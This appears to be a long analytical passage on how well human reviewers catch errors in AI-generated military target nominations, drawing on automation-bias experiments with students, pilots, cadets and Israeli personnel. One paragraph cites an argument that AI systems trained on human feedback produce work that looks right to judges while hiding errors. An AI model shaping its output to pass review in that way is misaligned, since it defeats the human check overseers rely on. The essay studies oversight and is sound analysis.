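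Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when an item is rare, people demand more evidence before they report it, but found no consistent sign that people become worse at telling it from its surroundings. For a reviewer, that means both the catch rate and the false rejection rate fall.

A hypothetical reviewer catches 70 per cent of wrong nominations and mistakenly rejects 20 per cent of right ones. If the reviewer becomes more reluctant to reject, and false rejections drop to 5 per cent, the catch rate falls to about 39 per cent under the standard model of such judgements. On a list of 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong, the reviewer's total mistakes fall from 210 to 106. That is an improvement if both kinds of mistake count equally, but the number of wrong targets approved roughly doubles, from 30 to 61.

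How far this carries over to targeting is uncertain. Smaller studies in the meta-analysis reported larger effects, which may reflect publication bias, and fewer than half of the eligible results came with usable data. The shift was also larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some tasks without such feedback, people instead broaden their idea of the rare category. A reviewer who learns weeks later, or never, whether a nomination was correct may be closer to that case. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute most misses of rare items to lapses of attention.

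Face matching is closer to verification than searching for letters is, but results on face matching conflict. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed nearly half of the mismatched pairs when 10 per cent of all pairs were mismatched, and a quarter when half were. In *You shall not pass*, participants made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer, even when the split was 80 to 20.

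In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) gave 78 people advice from face-matching software and varied the share of mismatched pairs from 50 to 10 to 5 per cent. Accuracy did not change significantly, though participants leaned towards answering "match" when mismatches were rare. The test was weak because the 5 per cent condition contained only two mismatched pairs.

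### Whether better software gets a weaker check

Other findings also suggest that the catch rate will fall as software improves. Kokje and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people relied more on the more accurate of two face-matching systems, even when nobody had told them which was more accurate. People also made more errors when given wrong advice after a run of correct advice.

The remaining errors may also be harder to see. If developers fix the obvious errors first, reviewers mostly face subtle ones that the experts who taught the software usually missed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about AI systems that do research, argues that training on human feedback favours work that looks right to human judges, so later human review is unlikely to catch its errors. Software trained on analysts' past decisions could have the same problem, though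 nobody appears to have measured this.

A weaker check will seldom cancel a large improvement in the software. With 10 per cent of nominations wrong and a catch rate of 60 per cent, 4.5 per cent of approved targets are wrong. If the software's error rate halves, the catch rate would have to fall below about 16 per cent before a larger share of approved targets was wrong. Small improvements are more easily lost. If the software's error rate falls only to 8 per cent and the catch rate drops to 45 per cent, 4.8 per cent of approved targets are wrong, slightly more than before the software improved.

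### More nominations, more wrong strikes

The number of wrong targets approved is the number of nominations multiplied by e(1 − c), so it can rise while the share of approved targets that are wrong falls. If 10 per cent of 1,000 nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors, 40 of the 895 approved targets are wrong. If 2 per cent of 10,000 nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 30 per cent of the errors, 140 of the 9,450 approved targets are wrong, or 1.5 per cent. The second list's error share is a third of the first's, but if the force strikes every approved target, the second list produces three and a half times as many wrong strikes. Reviewers would have to catch 80 per cent of the second list's errors to reduce its wrong targets to 40.

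In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 within a month. If 1 per cent of the 13,000 were wrong, there would have been 130 wrong strikes, but the true share is unknown. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, but recognising an object is only one step towards nominating it, so that figure does not give the error rate for nominations, e. At the 10 per cent error rate that journalists reported for Lavender, its 37,000 nominations would have included 3,700 wrong ones before any check.

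Mimran argues that the software's nominations replace weaker targets that an army would otherwise have struck. If so, the number of wrong strikes falls. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that forces currently use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. To the extent that he is right, many of the strikes add to those an army would have carried out anyway.

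When an army has more nominations than it can strike, it loses little by rejecting lawful ones, so its reviewers can be stricter. Under the same model, the reviewer who caught 39 per cent of errors while rejecting 5 per cent of lawful nominations would catch about 91 per cent by rejecting half of them. On the list of 10,000, that would cut the wrong targets approved from about 122 to 17 and still leave 4,900 lawful ones, provided reviewers could detect the errors from the evidence.

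## Laboratory evidence on people who follow wrong machine advice

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows which advice is wrong and decides what other evidence participants can see. Experiments can therefore measure n, the chance that a person notices and responds to an error that the available evidence reveals. Psychologists began these experiments in the 1990s with simulated cockpits.

### Students and pilots with imperfect aids

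*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned them that the aid sometimes erred and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

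The flights contained 100 events. The aid gave no alert for six of them and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without alerts (omission errors), while students without it missed 0.18 of them. The aided students also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors), although their instruments showed something else. Only one student made no commission errors, and 23 per cent made all six.

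In terms of the earlier formula, v was 1, because the evidence against each wrong instruction was on the screen and the students knew they could rely on it. They still caught only about 35 per cent of the wrong instructions.

When Skitka asked participants afterwards how often the aid had been right, they put the figure at about 82 per cent. It had been right 94 per cent of the time, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed its wrong advice. Asking analysts how much they trust their software may therefore do little to predict how many of its errors they will catch.

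The aid also helped on the 88 events it handled correctly, where students who had it gave about 83 correct responses, against 72 for students without it. Students with the aid had a higher total score too, at 88.7 out of 100 against 83.7. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) appears to describe the same experiment, and reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it. By the NASA report's figures, that is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

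A student who always followed the aid would have scored 88, so the students' own vigilance added less than one point. They correctly handled between five and six of the twelve events that the aid got wrong, but made errors on about five of the 88 that it got right. A force that measured only overall accuracy would see that the software had improved its results, but would learn almost nothing about whether the human check was working.

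Professional pilots also make these errors. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised airliners fly simulated flights with opportunities for both omission and commission errors. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. If analysts do the same, investigators who ask what evidence supported a bad strike may get sincere but false answers. Pilots who felt personally accountable checked more and made fewer errors, though the researchers' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

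Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews using an automated aid made omission and commission errors as often as people working alone. Cymek's pairs did better than individuals, but they searched their images separately and had no automated aid that could mislead them both.

### Where attention goes

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research and argued that complacency and automation bias both come largely from how people divide their attention. Someone doing several tasks gives less attention to whatever the machine is handling. Because the machine is usually right, this rarely does harm, and the person's attention drifts further. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency mainly in people doing several tasks at once, experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone does not overcome it.

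On this account, a person can make a commission error either by never looking at the contrary evidence or by looking at it without taking it in. A reviewer could open last week's photograph of the shop, see crates, and fail to register that they hold vegetables. The log of opened files would look the same as if the reviewer had checked properly.

Skitka's experiment fits the theory in part, since the joystick task ran continuously and needed the most attention. But students with the aid followed the target no better than the others and said they had worked just as hard, so any attention the aid saved did not improve their work elsewhere. Captain Hawkins says AI frees American analysts for verification, which is true only if the saved effort goes where commanders want it. One experiment with students cannot refute him, but it is a reason to ask for evidence.

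How often the machine errs also affects how closely people watch it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. In an aviation experiment, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied less as a traffic alert became more prone to false alarms. Both groups were adjusting sensibly to the machine's overall record, but people cannot tell from that record which alerts are false, so those who become warier may also ignore more true alerts.

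### Aids that recommend and aids that inform

Automation can take over more or less of a decision. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army paper on air defence, reproduces a ten-step scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At the second step the computer offers a complete set of possible actions, at the third it narrows them to a few, and at the fourth it suggests one. At the fifth it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at the sixth it goes ahead unless the operator objects in time. Software that nominates the shop is at about the fourth step, because it puts forward one conclusion and people must do more before anyone fires.

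Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, worked with Guerlain to map the steps in a controller's decisions for the Navy's Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile and find out which steps a computer might take over. They considered it equally important that they had identified where designers should not use automation. Cummings has also argued that people who accept a computer's solution tend to stop looking for information that contradicts it, and that urgency can make this worse.

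In 2007, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman compared automated aids that only organised information with aids that recommended a decision. Eighteen people in a simulated command post decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit. Reliable aids of both types made decisions faster. When the more reliable aids made a mistake, accuracy fell further with those that recommended a decision than with those that only organised information. The researchers found no such difference with the less reliable aids.

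The likely reason is that an aid that only presents information leaves the comparison to the person. An analyst who sees a list of van journeys, a record of night deliveries and the shop's opening hours has to put them together to reach any conclusion, and may notice on the way that the deliveries stopped in April. An analyst who sees "weapons store" already has a conclusion and needs to make the comparison only to reject it. If the aid is wrong often enough, people make the comparison anyway, which would explain why Rovira and colleagues found no difference at low reliability. The pattern is not universal, since in at least one comparison of three aids, automation bias appeared whatever the degree of automation.

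Another experiment, with a task much like target recognition, supports the writers who expect distrust. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues showed students photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave its verdict. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one, unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

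Skitka's students received feedback on their practice flights but apparently none on the flights that counted, so nobody told them when the aid was wrong. That may account for much of the difference between the two results. Targeting analysts may not get prompt feedback either, so they are probably more like Skitka's students.

### How hard the answer is to check

In 2012 Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of automation bias, many of them from medicine. They pooled the medical experiments that allowed a comparison and found that people given wrong advice by a decision-support system were 26 per cent more likely to decide wrongly than people with no system. If clinicians working alone would misjudge 30 cases in 100, those given wrong advice would misjudge about 38.

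That effect is much smaller than Skitka's, but the two figures measure different things. Goddard's group compared people with and without the wrong advice. Skitka counted how often people followed it, and some of those people would have made the same mistake without it.

Lyell and Coiera examined whether the type of task helps explain automation bias. Most researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, believed that the bias occurs only when people have several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera screened 890 papers and kept 40 in which participants could have checked the machine and done the task without it. They found automation bias in single tasks too. These tasks usually involved diagnosis, or working out what is going on, and had answers that were hard to check.

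Verification is hard in their sense when a person must hold many pieces of information in mind and relate them to each other. Skitka's students only had to glance at a gauge. An analyst trying to establish what the shop is may have to compare images from four dates, judge whether two informants are really independent, and work out whose phone was at the depot. Even a reviewer with a single file and no distractions may defer to the software because checking it takes so much mental effort.

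If that is right, identity checks will differ greatly. Checking whether the coordinates match the building in the photograph is a simple comparison, but judging whether a man belongs to an armed group requires the reviewer to weigh other explanations for weeks of his behaviour. An army that measured how often reviewers caught errors in the first kind of check would learn little about the second.

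Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 newer studies in 2025, most of them about AI. They too found that the difficulty of checking affects automation bias, as do users' knowledge of AI, professional expertise and thinking style. They thought the most practical remedy was getting users to put more effort into checking, and were less hopeful about explanations of the machine's reasoning.

### Thirty seconds to decide

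Experiments on time pressure support critics of fast targeting less than they might expect. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System*, participants matched missiles to missions, as a strike planner does, and had less time towards the end. They used the automation significantly more often when time was short, though using an aid more often is different from accepting its mistakes. The researchers found no significant change in how participants approached the problem.

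In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School tested whether people accept a chatbot's mistakes. They gave participants seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Most participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and, for others, the tempting wrong answer with a short, confident explanation.

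In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. People without the chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71 per cent when it was set to be right and 32 per cent when it was set to be wrong. Having the chatbot raised people's confidence in their answers by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, although it was wrong about half the time.

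In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest unlimited time. In the third, with 450 people, they paid some participants for each right answer and told them immediately whether each answer was right. If we count every answer a participant got from the chatbot as a nomination, we can calculate a catch rate and a false rejection rate for each group. The last column of the table applies the earlier formula to those rates, assuming that 10 per cent of nominations are wrong.

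| Group | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Wrong share of what people approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 8.7% |
| Second, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 9.4% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% | 10.6% |
| Third, no money or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 9.2% |
| Third, money and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 6.5% |

The time limit made people reject more right answers but not follow more wrong ones, so they turned down good advice slightly more often than bad. Reviewers who did the same would pass on a list slightly less accurate than the software's. But the change in how well people separated good advice from bad was within the range of chance, and Shaw and Nave marked unfinished puzzles as incorrect, so some of the apparent rejections may come from people who ran out of time.

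Gupta (2026) overstates the certainty of Shaw and Nave's result in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article about the war with Iran, writing that the 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" of surrendering to a faulty AI. Shaw and Nave do report an odds ratio of 3.19, but the plausible range runs from 1.03, which is almost no effect, to 9.88.

The ratio also compares people who accepted the wrong answer with people who rejected it and then solved the puzzle. Under the time limit, correct solutions after rejecting the wrong answer fell from about 18 per cent of the cases in which the chatbot misled someone to 6 per cent. Most of the difference came from people who rejected the wrong answer and then gave another wrong one. A reviewer who did the same would still have caught the error, since rejecting the vegetable shop does not require finding the real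 weapons store.

The time limit lowered accuracy without the chatbot from 47 to 33 per cent, and an analyst who has to reason quickly about a difficult file will presumably reason worse too. But the groups with unlimited time and no reward still followed between 75 and 80 per cent of the wrong answers, so giving analysts more time would probably not be enough on its own to fix a weak check.

### How far the results carry over

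Many participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers, but pilots made the same kinds of error in the simulator. Professional skill therefore does not remove the problem, though it may reduce it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin found that West Point cadets relied on an algorithm more appropriately than the general public did.

The artificial tasks are a bigger problem, especially in the Wharton work. Shaw and Nave chose puzzles that tempt people towards a particular mistake and then had the chatbot recommend it. People working alone got over half the answers wrong, so many who "followed" the chatbot might have gone wrong without it. The drop from 46 to 32 per cent correct is a clearer measure of its effect, equal to about 14 extra errors in every 100 answers. If the advice affected only those who asked for it, it caused roughly 27 extra errors in every 100 answers that people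 sought help with, which is still serious but far below three quarters.

Targeting may share this feature of the puzzles, since the software's mistakes tend to be objects that look like real targets. The experiments were easier than the real task in one respect, because the chatbot was wrong about half the time and people find rare errors harder to spot.

Some of what researchers call bias may also be sensible behaviour. Checking an aid that is right 94% of the time takes effort and seldom changes the answer, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. Lyell and Coiera complained that few studies tested whether people made significantly more errors with the aid than without it. Following the wrong instructions in Skitka's experiment is hard to defend as sensible, since the students knew that the instruments were always right, but a student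 who cared only about the total score still lost little by obeying.

How much checking is sensible depends on how serious a mistake would be. In the cockpit game, missing a gauge and pressing a wrong button were about equally serious. A reviewer who approves a wrong nomination may kill a family, which is far worse than spending ten minutes checking a correct one. Analysts who understand this might check harder than undergraduates. The third Wharton experiment suggests that they could, since participants given both money and feedback rejected wrong answers twice as often and right answers slightly less often. However, the design cannot separate the effect of money from that of feedback, and a reviewer can have strong reasons to be right without ever receiving feedback.

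Of the four views, the one that attributes the quality of the check to the organisation best fits the laboratory evidence. Catch rates varied a great deal with the conditions, and organisations control many of these, including whether the software recommends or only informs, how many other jobs the reviewer has, how hard the evidence is to compare, and whether anyone tells reviewers about their mistakes. No experiment described here tested an organisation, so the support is indirect.

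The experiments support the official view least. The IDF and US Central Command rely on trained people to examine the evidence for themselves, but Skitka's students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions even though they had evidence they knew to be perfect. Critics are right to expect human review to be a poor check by default, though the experiments give less reason to blame speed than the critics' argument suggests. Dzindolet's students show that people do distrust machines, but this distrust seems to depend on seeing the machine fail.

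## Experiments with soldiers, cadets and the public on AI target advice

Since 2022, researchers have tested how people respond when a machine labels something as an enemy or not an enemy. They have recruited members of the public in nine countries, West Point cadets, and Israeli and American military personnel. Their findings seem to contradict each other. In one experiment, people reversed most of the decisions that a robot contradicted at random. In another, military personnel approved fewer strikes when a machine had supplied the intelligence.

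### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, report the largest of these experiments, a survey of about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The samples are representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they cover only city dwellers. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own military or to an enemy's. They had a guide to the wing's taper and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. In five practice rounds they had no time limit and learned at once whether they had been right.

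Ten scored rounds followed, five easier and five harder. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and the researchers partly or completely hid some of the aircraft's features. After each answer, a "team member" usually made a recommendation, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the team member was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished "extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and whether its recommendation was right.

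Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall with knowledge of it. People who know nothing about AI would be wary of it. People who know a little would trust it too much, because they feel they understand it but cannot yet recognise its limits, a form of overconfidence known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. People who know a lot would rely on it about as much as it deserves. To test this, the researchers scored each participant's background in AI using quiz questions, practical experience such as programming, and how much the person had heard or read about AI.

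The answers followed roughly that curve. After AI advice, participants with the lowest background score changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with more background and fell to 16 per cent at the top of the scale. The rise was largest for familiarity, meaning exposure to AI through news, friends or work, where the rate went from 19 to 29 per cent before falling to 22. Exposure to AI seems to have made people more deferential than factual knowledge of it did.

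However, the curve is a poor measure of excessive trust because it shows how often people changed their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. Horowitz and Kahn describe the people at the bottom of the scale, who changed their answers 20 per cent of the time, as averse to AI, and those at the top, who did so 16 per cent of the time, as relying on it appropriately. The lower rate cannot by itself be a sign of good judgement if the higher one is a sign of aversion.

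Better evidence comes from a smaller analysis of participants who had done badly in practice. Among them, the share of changes that replaced a wrong answer with a right one rose with background in AI, from about half, where advice does as much harm as good, to nearly 70 per cent.

The location of the peak is also uncertain. In the raw averages, people changed their answers most when their background score was near the average of about 0.22. In the statistical model, which adjusts for age, education and other differences, the published coefficients put the peak at about 0.42. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so if the model's estimate is right, most people were still on the rising part of the curve and the evidence for the fall comes from a minority. The public may therefore defer to AI more as it learns a little more about it.

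Most participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers on the five practice pictures, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the two kinds of aircraft apart has good reason to take advice, and the participants seemed to recognise this. Those who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every one right.

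In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers more often on the advice of a human analyst than of an algorithm when the adviser had finished its testing and training. When the adviser was still in training, they changed their answers more often for the algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect an algorithm still in training to do better than a person still in training.

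### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets taking it and offered a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course's points for completing the survey. The researchers compared the cadets who took part with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

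The researchers looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where reading the guide carefully could give the answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and young members of the public in 9.0 per cent. In a later analysis that adjusted for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex, Kahn and colleagues estimated the rates at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the young public.

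Nearly all of that difference comes from the denominator. The lower figures are shares of all trials, including the roughly half in which the AI's advice was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The higher figures are shares of the trials with wrong advice only. Halving the denominator gives almost the same result as the researchers' adjusted analysis.

| | Cadets | Public aged 25 or under |
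|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials in which people followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice, if that was half | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Researchers' adjusted rate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The higher figures are the ones to use, because they show how often a wrong recommendation changed someone's mind.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets refused correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The trial counts cast doubt on this. The researchers write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, would produce about 524 trials in total, and the 702 members of the public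 would produce about 1,560. These totals are so close to the reported 516 and 1,592 that the reported counts seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant.

If so, the cadets' 229 refusals came from about 258 trials with correct advice, a rate of 89 per cent. That is hard to believe unless many of these cadets had been right from the start and kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed, which is not aversion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the adviser.

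The lower error rate also leaves out some wrong identifications that matter to a reviewer. When a participant had already misidentified the aircraft and the AI made the same mistake, the participant kept the wrong answer, but the researchers did not count it as automation bias because the answer had not changed.

Practice scores allow a rough estimate of how many AI errors people would catch. Cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice pictures correctly, and the young public 52 per cent. If their first answers in the scored rounds were equally accurate, then out of 100 pictures that the AI got wrong, cadets would misread 23 at first and switch from a right answer to the AI's wrong one on about 8 more. They would accept 31 errors and catch 69. The public would misread 48 and switch on about 18, catching 34. The scored rounds had time limits and hidden features, so the true catch rates could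 well be lower. On these assumptions, most of the accepted errors were ones that both the person and the AI made, and counting only changes of mind misses them.

It is hard to say why the cadets did better than the public, because the two groups differed in several ways. The cadets were better at the task, but practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice. They were also more often male (72 per cent against 43), more often studying science or engineering, and had a stronger background in AI, scoring 0.41 on average against 0.25. All of them were at one American institution, while the public came from nine countries.

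The surveys also differed in timing, since the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when far more people had used chatbots. Kahn and colleagues argue that this does not matter, because identifying aircraft does not require knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But they also attribute some of the cadets' higher scores to greater exposure to AI since 2022, and Horowitz and Kahn had found that such exposure affects how often people follow an algorithm. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of military training.

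The cadets also responded to how the researchers described the adviser. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when it was described as having finished testing and 4.6 per cent when it was not. The young public changed their answers at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). The cadets treated AI and human advisers similarly, changing 6.5 per cent of answers for an AI and 6.1 per cent for a human analyst. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of "justified confidence", meaning trust that matches a system's real accuracy.

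The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong as often as the other. It was sensible for the cadets to trust it more, because more testing is normally a good reason for more trust, but their only evidence of the testing was a sentence on a screen. Officers who tell reviewers that their software has passed extensive tests may make the reviewers more deferential, and the reviewers usually have no way to check the claim.

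The cadets' opinions about AI were also mixed. They found it more exciting than the public did and worried more about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while many more of the public agreed than disagreed. All the figures for how often people changed their answers need some caution. Kahn and colleagues' summary tables also give overall rates of 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, about twice those in their text, and they don't explain the difference. Comparisons between groups are safer to use than the rates themselves.

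### When people can barely see, and when they can see well

Participants in the aircraft task could compare the picture with a guide. Those in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, a 2024 paper by the cognitive scientist Colin Holbrook of the University of California, Merced, and his colleagues, had only their memories. The paper reports two experiments with more than 500 civilians in total, first students and then people online. The researchers began by showing participants photographs of civilians, including children, and of the destruction that drone strikes leave behind. Each participant then played the operator of an armed drone and saw a rapid series of images, each with a symbol for an enemy or a civilian. One image came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire.

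A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participant at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decisions in most cases, and their final choices were substantially less accurate than their first ones. Their confidence rose when the robot agreed and fell when it disagreed. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference, and people trusted a more humanlike robot only slightly more. The effect therefore does not seem to depend on the robot's body, which makes it more relevant to software that nominates targets.

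Deferring in this situation is easier to defend than obeying a wrong instruction in Skitka's cockpit. The participants had seen each image only briefly and had nothing on the screen to check, so they could reasonably suppose that a robot would remember better. In the earlier formula, v was close to zero, because no evidence that could expose the robot's error was still available. But the participants' own memories, though imperfect, were the only real information in the exchange, and they discarded it by deferring so often.

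In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, the Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe experiments in which participants chose whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. In only some of the scenes, participants had "vision AI", software that detects and tracks things on a screen and labels them as, for example, a person or a vehicle. The team ran the experiments in 2024 with a commercial system called Athena AI, and specialists from the Australian Defence Force Academy helped to design the scenes.

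The labels made no significant difference, for better or worse, at least in fairly simple situations where people felt confident in what they saw. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some of the alarm about such software is premature and some of the optimism may be unfounded. They designed the experiment to control for outside influences more carefully than an earlier pilot had. In an article that appears to describe the pilot, the Australian Army Research Centre reports a similar suspicion that people may sometimes ignore a tool's data, although most researchers had assumed that users always give it some weight.

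One advantage of these experiments is that the researchers watched what people did instead of asking what they would do. They are less useful as evidence about nominations. A label that reads "person" adds almost nothing to what a soldier can already see. The software that nominated the shop combined months of phone records and van journeys, which a reviewer cannot look at the way a soldier looks at a street. An experiment that finds no significant difference can also miss a small one, and a small change in how often people shoot could mean many deaths in a long campaign.

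### Israeli personnel and a copy of a real system

*Black Box Warfare* used participants and equipment closer to those in real targeting. Shandler, Shereshevsky and Gross replicated the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system that a military uses in targeting. They tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa, the plan was for participants in simulated scenarios to assess intelligence about a target from either an AI or human analysts.

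Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially when the strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes that he and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias "in this context". This is the strongest evidence for the view that soldiers distrust machines, because the sample was large and military and the software looked realistic.

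The abstract and Shereshevsky's summary both describe participants' willingness to approve. Neither mentions a wrong recommendation that participants could have detected or reports how often they caught errors. Calculating a catch rate would require planted errors.

The comparison with human officers also cannot rule out automation bias. In this study, aversion means approving the machine's proposals less often than an officer's, but whether people show automation bias depends on how accurate the machine is. Suppose 40 of every 100 proposed strikes were mistaken, and participants approved 90 of every 100 when an officer proposed them and 80 when the machine did. The researchers would find aversion, yet only 60 of the machine's proposals would be sound, so participants would have approved at least 20 mistaken strikes on its advice.

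The researchers also tested whether "explainable AI" features, which show users some of the basis for a recommendation, would change how people responded. In the second experiment, these features added three points of source data for each proposed strike, according to a reader who commented on Schneier's post and cited figures in the paper. According to the abstract, the features reduced algorithm aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations". Shereshevsky goes further, saying that the extra detail eliminated the gap between the two groups.

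Reduced aversion presumably means that participants approved more of the machine's proposals. Whether that is an improvement depends on how good those proposals were compared with the officers'. To find out, the researchers would have to include some proposals whose source data did not support the strike, and see whether participants rejected those more often once they could read the data.

Press reports about AI targeting in Gaza may also have affected participants' answers. The researchers designed the project after those reports appeared, so many participants had probably heard the accusation that Israeli officers approve whatever the machine proposes. A participant who knows that researchers are studying this can easily show independence by holding back. According to the abstract, trust in the system also varied with personal predispositions, the stakes and the interface, so an average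 for 2,015 people does not describe how the officers in one targeting cell would behave.

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College also studied military opinion in *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025), but he asked US officers about AI in strategic deliberations, such as advising leaders on whether to escalate a crisis. He used a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can work out how much each feature matters. He found that officers' trust depended on a "tightly calibrated" set of technical, operational and oversight considerations.

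That makes it less likely that officers accept or reject AI wholesale, but it is evidence only of which systems they say they would trust, and opinions are a weak guide to behaviour here. Skitka's students underrated their aid's accuracy and still obeyed most of its wrong instructions. An officer could likewise want strict testing and oversight and still approve the fortieth target on a list without opening its file.

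### How distrust and deference can both appear

Much of the apparent contradiction between the experiments disappears when they are compared by how well people could judge for themselves. In the Australian simulations, people relied on what they saw, and the labels made no significant difference. The cadets, who identified the aircraft fairly well, gave up a right answer in about 8 per cent of trials with wrong advice. The young members of the public, whose practice scores were close to chance, did so in about 18 per cent. Holbrook's participants, who had only a fading memory to rely on, reversed most of the decisions that the robot disputed. The tasks and samples differ too much to establish a precise relationship, but the pattern fits Horowitz and Kahn's finding that the people who scored worst in practice changed their answers most.

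This pattern is worrying for targeting because reviewers will tend to resist the software when they can see the answer for themselves and defer to it when they cannot. An officer watching live video of a water tank will overrule a label that reads "fuel tank". The same officer has little evidence to go on when the software matches a man's movements to those of a militant, and a wrong match of that kind is the sort of error reviewers most need to catch.

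The timing of the machine's advice also matters. In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants gave their own answers before they saw the machine's. People who have committed to an answer are often slow to abandon it, whoever disagrees. The cadets, for example, changed only about 6 per cent of their answers, whether the advice came from human analysts or AI. Researchers can mistake this reluctance for distrust of machines. A reviewer in a targeting cell usually sees the machine's conclusion first. The cadets' low rate of following wrong advice therefore reflects easier conditions than most reviewers work under, and it may make a normal check look better than it is.

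The same person can make both errors. Suppose a reviewer accepts the software's label whenever she is unsure and ignores it whenever she is sure. She will let a wrong nomination through if she is unsure about it, and reject a right one if she is confidently mistaken about it, even though her trust in the machine is the same in both cases. Relatedly, Kahn and colleagues treat bias and aversion as separate problems, and argue that reducing one does not automatically reduce the other. Telling this reviewer to be more sceptical would probably help her with the first nomination but not the second.

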